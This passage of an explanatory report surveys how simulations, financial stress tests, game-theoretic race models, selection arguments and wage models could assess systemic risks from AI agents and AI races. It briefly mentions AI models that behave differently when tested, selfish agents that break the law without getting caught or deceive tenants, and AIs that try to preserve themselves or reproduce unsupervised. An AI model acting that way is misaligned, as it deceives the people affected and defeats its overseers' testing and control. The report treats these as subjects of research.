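Nobody could check the projection directly, because both the government and the public acted, but it was still useful for some decisions. Even if the true figure had been a quarter of 510,000, doing nothing would have led to more than 125,000 deaths, and the case for acting would have been strong. However, a plan for the number of hospital beds based on the projection would have been badly wrong. A simulation of AI's effects could likewise support decisions that would be right across the whole range of plausible results.

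### What the methods would need for AI

The table shows what might take the place of the usual data.

| What researchers need | In finance | In epidemiology | For AI agents | Who would have the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The condition of each unit | Balance sheets | Immunity | Model version, instructions, permissions and spending limits | Developers and the companies that use the agents |
| The links between units | Debts and shared holdings | Contacts | Messages, payments, and shared models or data | Platforms, payment firms and cloud companies |
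| Signs of trouble | Missed payments and margin calls | Case reports | Logs and incident reports | Mostly the companies that use the agents |

Financial regulators can demand balance sheets, and doctors have to report certain diseases, but no authority has a comparable overview of AI agents. When one company's shopping agent deals with another company's sales agent, each company may see only its own side. Companies also have reasons not to share their logs, such as protecting trade secrets and customers' privacy.

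Regulators know more about AI in finance than in other sectors, but even there they could fall behind. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey firms' use of AI every two years, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). In the June speech, Breeden said that by 2024 the length of software task that the best models could complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold between surveys.

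Incident reports and contagion models also depend on something going wrong at a recognisable moment. When every agent works as intended, as in the earlier example of four shops, there may be no fault to report. Gradual disempowerment would be harder still to detect this way. A government can come to depend less on its citizens' taxes without defaulting on a debt, and a worker can lose bargaining power without any event that counts as an incident. These tools are therefore much better suited to failures that spread quickly than to a slow loss of influence.

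### Agents that adapt

AI agents, like people and unlike viruses, can change their behaviour in response to a policy announcement, so the Lucas critique applies to them. A contagion model fitted to their past behaviour could therefore misjudge the effect of a new trading rule.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to interpret or predict the agents. The paper recommends simpler rules for central banks and separate markets that preserve a human fallback. Keeping the markets separate may be hard if traders can profit by moving between them.

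The number of agents can also affect the outcome. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which randomly paired language-model agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Some groups settled on a word that their members had individually disfavoured. Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups, but the group size at which they became almost certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

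In the simple epidemic formula, R doesn't depend on the size of the population, so epidemiologists can learn from a small outbreak how a large one would start. The word experiments suggest that researchers can't rely on small tests of AI agents in the same way. A test with 50 agents might produce one outcome and a population of 5,000 the opposite.

### What financial authorities have tried

Financial authorities have started to study these risks, though much of their work concerns cyberattacks or the conduct of individual firms. A British parliamentary committee recommended stress tests for market shocks driven by AI and accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. In April 2026, Breeden rejected that description and said the Bank was already analysing AI scenarios. The Bank said that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but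 that the risk could grow quickly.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank said in November it would include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience. That test will examine how firms cope with cyberattacks and interrupted services. It will not cover what happens when many trading agents sell at once, which the Bank has looked at separately. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how markets might react when many agents respond to similar information.

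AI also appears in the Bank of England's second system-wide exercise, which covers private lending and investment. In the scenario, described in the Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), technology shares fall by half, partly because investors expect AI to disrupt software companies. AI is part of the economic shock, but the participants are still human-run firms. Results are due in early 2027, according to Central Banking's *BoE launches system-wide test on private markets*.

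The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from major economies, published a report in October 2025 on how to monitor AI adoption and the weaknesses it creates. In June 2026, the Board began consulting on good practice for firms that adopt AI. Better practice at each firm would reduce some dangers, but not those that arise when sensible firms use similar agents.

EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a warning from Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, that AI agents could move customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. Barr was also concerned about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data.

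The most direct attempt to study such behaviour is *Project Logos*, a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It puts language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare these AI agents with agents that follow simple rules, find out what makes the AI agents act alike, and test ways to prevent this. For instance, they could give every AI agent the same bad news and vary only how many of them use the same model.

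A future system-wide exercise could also include the agents that firms use. Regulators could run the same agents through a simulated crisis hundreds of times, which they can't do with human traders, and would see what the agents do instead of relying on what firms say they would do. The agents might still act differently in a real crisis, because some models, as Breeden notes, behave differently when people test them. Firms would also have to hand over agents whose strategies they regard as trade secrets.

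## What formal economic and evolutionary models can establish

Formal models require no logs, balance sheets or willing participants. Researchers write their assumptions as equations and derive what follows. If the derivation is correct, the conclusion must hold wherever the assumptions do. One run of an agent-based model also proves that its rules lead to a particular outcome, but only for one set of numerical inputs, while a derivation can cover all of them at once. Researchers can change one assumption and check whether the conclusion still follows. This shows which assumptions matter most, but not whether they are true.

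### A race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

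A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and is now more likely to cause a disaster if it does, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

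s = μ/(en)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and cause a disaster 60% of the time.

The table gives the chance of disaster at e = 1, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived for three levels of knowledge. When μ is 10, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

| What teams know | μ = 2: two teams / five teams | μ = 10: two teams / five teams |
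|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| Only their own | 33% / 67% | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% / 67% | 9.7% / 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, and that adding teams usually does too. When all capabilities are public, the leading team skimps on safety if another team is close behind, which is more likely when there are more teams.

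Both conclusions have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with more teams, so the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams, and enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

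Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where d is its lead, m is the "decisiveness" of the race, and e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.72. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and more than 99% if m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically, and which effect is larger depends on m. They illustrate the value of knowing about a gap with Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build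 one.

The effect of a gap between rivals may also depend on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a state trailing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of that work, a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile.

### When carelessness spreads

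The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model work out their best choice in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a model from evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. Careless developers work v times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A third type starts carefully and then copies its rival's last move.

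Suppose the race is short and the final prize matters far more than any profit along the way. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, but they finish v times as fast, so their expected gain per round is v(1 − p) times as large. Developers as a group therefore do better by being careful if

p > 1 − 1/v

But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, which makes carelessness attractive to copy. Han and colleagues found that careful behaviour spreads only if

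p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, carelessness spreads and gives developers the best result. Above 78%, precautions spread and give the best result. In between, all developers would gain from precautions, but carelessness spreads anyway. Han and colleagues think a short race needs safety rules only in this middle range.

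They measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. A 30% chance of a setback may be worth taking for a company that can lose only its own investment, but not for the public if the setback is a catastrophe. Counting the public's losses would widen the range in which rules help.

When the risk of a setback is 60%, most developers end up careless in a short race, but careful developers do better in a long one, where profits along the way matter more than the prize for winning.

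### When rivals have a reason to slow down

Some models give more pessimistic results because they leave out the danger to the racers themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country tries to maximize its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula doesn't include disaster, so a country that slows down for safety loses ground and gains nothing. The result that countries choose too little safety therefore follows almost directly from the goals the model assigns them.

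Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, gave the danger a larger role. They asked when two profit-seeking firms would voluntarily slow down, as several AI company leaders had proposed in September 2026. In their model, each firm can race, pause or choose any speed in between, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

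The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last. Racing can persist partly because the danger depends on the most capable firm, so a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by stopping.

For example, suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety knowledge would lower each firm's annual profit growth by about 10 percentage points. Both firms would earn more by slowing to that pace if racing carried an annual risk of disaster above about 10%. At 5%, they would earn more by racing, although few other people would accept that risk. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would be more willing to slow down if they counted society's losses as well as their own.

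*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The paper gives a racing country a safety level of 0.85. If that means a 15% chance of a disaster worth 0, even a country certain to win by racing gets only 0.85 on average. Two equal countries that both pause get 1 − W/2 each, which is better if W is below 0.3. A country that believes the winner takes everything (W = 1) would still race.

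Transparency helps sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a longer delay before deployment lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can't use what they know about a rival to enforce restraint.

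But some disclosures can speed up a race. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) modelled a laboratory that can prove it has found a dangerous capability. A public warning helps others prepare, but it is also evidence that the laboratory is making fast progress, and a rival may respond by investing sooner. In the model, advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

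### Selection among firms and AI systems

Evolutionary theorists describe competition between types with the replicator equation:

rate of change of x = x(f − F)

Here x is a type's share of the population, f is its growth rate and F is the average growth rate. Any type that grows faster than average gains share, whether it is a species, a company or a computer program.

Suppose careless AI firms start with 1% of a market, so the ratio of careless to careful business is 1 to 99. If careless firms grow by 12% a year and careful ones by 10%, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.12/1.10 each year. Careless firms reach half the market after

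ln(99) / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 255 years

If careless firms grow by 50% a year instead of 12%, they take over in about 15 years instead of 255. The argument has the same form in both cases, but the speed matters for policy. A tax that took two percentage points off careless firms' growth would prevent the 255-year takeover but delay the 15-year one by only about eight months.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will shape AI because AI systems vary, new versions resemble old ones, and some spread faster than others. He then argues that the systems that spread fastest will tend to be selfish. For example, an agent with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" will usually outperform one that never breaks the law, because it has more options.

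The three conditions guarantee that some traits will spread, but not that selfishness will be one of them. That depends on whether people and companies copy selfish systems more than others, and few people want to hire a ruthless assistant. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked for an actual model in which people copy and recommend AIs that please them, and can reward or stop funding an AI according to how it performs.

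Hendrycks had partly anticipated this. People under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would prefer. Cowen's first point is also more reassuring for buyers than for anyone else, since a landlord might be happy with an agent that deceives tenants.

Hendrycks's paper also defines "selfish" broadly. An AI that puts people out of work often counts as selfish even if it has no intentions. Selfish AIs in this sense could spread while doing just what their owners want, so the paper's conclusion is less alarming than it sounds, although their spread would be enough to cause gradual disempowerment.

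*The Selfish Machine* distinguishes the selection argument from an older argument that AI systems will try to preserve themselves unless their designers prevent it. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) disputes that selection planned by people will favour selfish AIs, but agrees with Hendrycks that AIs could be gravely dangerous if they reproduced without supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way.

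Hendrycks says that with the three conditions in place, the risk becomes "a question of degree". Anyone arguing that selection will be weak would have to show that AIs adapt slowly, that there are few different ones and that they compete little. Hendrycks stresses that selection works by generations rather than years. If the growth rates of 12% and 10% applied to each weekly version of an AI system, the 255-year takeover would take about five years. A formal model can't establish whether the advantage is that large or whether it lasts from one version to the next.

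### Wages when machines can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages as the result of a race between automation, which takes tasks from workers, and investment, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

A much simpler model contains both forces. Suppose output is the geometric average of the amounts of all tasks done. Machines can do a share, a, of those tasks as well as people can, and there are m machines per worker. The wage is then

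(m(1 − a)/a)^a

until it falls to 1, at which point a worker earns no more than a machine.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 13.1 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

When automation goes from 50% to 80% of tasks, wages fall if there are ten machines per worker but rise if there are 100. Once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 in either case.

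The results of Korinek and Suh's model depend mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there is none, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can keep growing as long as investment keeps up. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. The model doesn't predict when this would happen. Korinek and Suh took their timelines for full automation, 20 years in one scenario and five in another, from estimates by Geoffrey Hinton. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also identifies the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between the scenarios.

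*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computers being able to do all economically valuable work. It concludes that wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do a person's work, and that labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) praises this economic definition of AGI because it makes a rigorous debate possible.

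People may still have jobs in this economy. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that future growth may not depend on many of today's jobs, in which case nobody may bother to automate them. A government that watched only employment could therefore miss the change.

Labour's share of income can vanish without making people poor. In the simple model with ten machines per worker, a worker who owns ten machines has an income of 11 after full automation, of which only 1 is a wage. But this depends on people keeping what they own. Douglas, who works on gradual disempowerment with Kulveit and colleagues, complains that many models treat property rights and other foundations of society "as axiomatic". He wants models in which these foundations can break down, and historical studies of when they have.

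Even a small annual risk of losing property adds up over a long period. If there is a 1% chance each year that a government or company takes people's machines, the chance that people still own them after a century is 37%. At 0.1% a year, it is 90%. A growth model that takes property rights as given sets this risk to zero. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that the risk would rise as the state came to need its citizens less, so a better model would link the risk to labour's share of income.

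Douglas also suggests imagining a world in which people and AIs could trade and bargain without friction, or one in which a strong world government could regulate competition. Any risk left in either world would have a cause other than competition. He expects some to remain, partly because technology can make people harm themselves even when nobody gains a competitive advantage from it.

### Adding people who fight back

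Some critics think gradual scenarios leave out important causes. Jedlička argues that they should include social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people and institutions shape what a technology does. Workers may organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did over AI in 2023. Europe, China and the United States may adopt AI at different speeds. The expectation of very powerful AI could by itself set off a sudden political break, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", so the change might not be gradual.

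This is a fair criticism of any single smooth forecast, but these mechanisms don't all favour human influence. Jedlička says early choices can lock a society into a technology, as happened with the width of railway tracks. Lock-in would make lost influence harder to recover. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies might form a political bloc to defend AI, and he concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived.

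An invented model can contain both resistance and gradual decline. Let H be human influence, from 0 to 1, and suppose

rate of change of H = −k + bH(1 − H)

In a simple model, human influence H starts at 1 and AI reduces it by k each year. People restore bH(1 − H) a year, because they try harder the more influence they have lost but succeed only in proportion to the influence they still have. If b is 0.2, they can restore at most 0.05 a year, when H is one half. With k = 0.04, the decline stops at about 72% of the original influence. With k = 0.06, it continues to zero despite the resistance.

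The collapse depends on the assumption that people become less able to resist as they lose influence. If their efforts depended only on how much they had lost, the last term would be b(1 − H), and even with k = 0.06 the decline would stop at 70%. Kulveit and colleagues make the same assumption about revolt, which they expect security forces that run on AI to make ineffective. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether resistance weakens, which listing more social mechanisms can't settle by itself.

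The numbers in this example have no real units. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges the same problem with its formula for the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to control them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the paper treats the gap as a way to organise questions rather than as something to calculate.

### Whether a model without data is evidence

Han and colleagues argue that theoretical models are necessary because data on the AI race are hard to obtain. Cowen reports that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asks how well validated a model should be before a prominent researcher announces such a figure. Both can be right, because a model needs much less validation to help explain how a race might work than to estimate the probability of doom.

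A model can disprove a general claim without data, since one counterexample is enough. Fudenberg and Koh's model disproves the claim that rivalry always forces profit-seeking firms to race, and the middle range in Han and colleagues' model disproves the claim that firms will adopt any precaution that benefits them all.

Models are less reliable about the direction of an effect. Less enmity makes a disaster less likely at every level of knowledge that Armstrong and colleagues considered, but the effect of knowledge changes direction from model to model. A conclusion is more convincing if models with different assumptions agree on it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports the worry about extra competitors, because dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. But race models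 are often partly based on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments.

Without data, models can establish almost nothing about how large or how likely an effect is. The 42% risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model is not a forecast, because nobody knows the real value of μ. If a researcher proves that certain assumptions lead to disaster, and thinks there is a 30% chance that those assumptions are true, the 30% comes from the researcher's judgement, not the proof.

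Cowen's objection to the 80% figure is therefore sound. The model he asked for could have shown how strongly buyers would have to reward ruthlessness before ruthless agents took over, but a better figure would also have required measuring how strongly buyers actually reward it.

### Choosing what to measure

Researchers can use a model to find the facts on which its conclusion depends. The measurements in the table are suggestions.

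| Conclusion | What it depends on | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rival firms can restrain themselves | How soon each firm sees the other's progress | The time between a model's first use inside a company and its release |
| Careless firms take over a market | The difference in growth rates | Customers gained or lost when a firm drops a precaution |
| Wages collapse | Whether AI runs out of harder tasks to learn | The share of new kinds of work that AI can't do, year by year |
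| People stop losing influence | Whether resistance weakens as influence falls | How often strikes change policy in states that depend less on workers' taxes |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into three parts and estimates the size of each: impatience, the danger each firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Separating them is useful because their remedies differ. For example, merging all the laboratories would end the contest but not their owners' impatience.

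Models can also show when an obvious measurement would mislead. In one equilibrium of Ding's model, paying laboratories to issue warnings produces more warnings and makes each one more likely to speed up a rival, but a rival still infers the same thing about the sender's progress from a warning. Someone who studied only the content of the warnings would see no change, so researchers should also track how much rivals invest afterwards.

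In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race model on people. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but a winner who had used it could lose everything. The maximum chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%.

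The table shows what a player can expect if both players make the same choice in every round of a race that lasts nine rounds, the average length. The winner gets a prize of 100, and tied players share it.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
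| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by doing the same as the rival. These simple strategies suggest that an experimenter should look closely at what players see their rivals do, and should not be surprised if behaviour is similar at 60% and 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. In one version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would make one next. Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often.

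These patterns came from an exploratory analysis after the planned predictions had failed. Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model that reproduced the overall pattern, but they chose its strategies and fitted its settings using the same data, so it still needs to be tested on new data. A rival's move may also be a response to the player's own earlier moves. Researchers could rule this out by pairing people with a program that makes unsafe moves at random.

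In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game and checked whether the models understood it before interpreting their choices. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate their expected payoff. Giving them the correct arithmetic sometimes changed their later choices.
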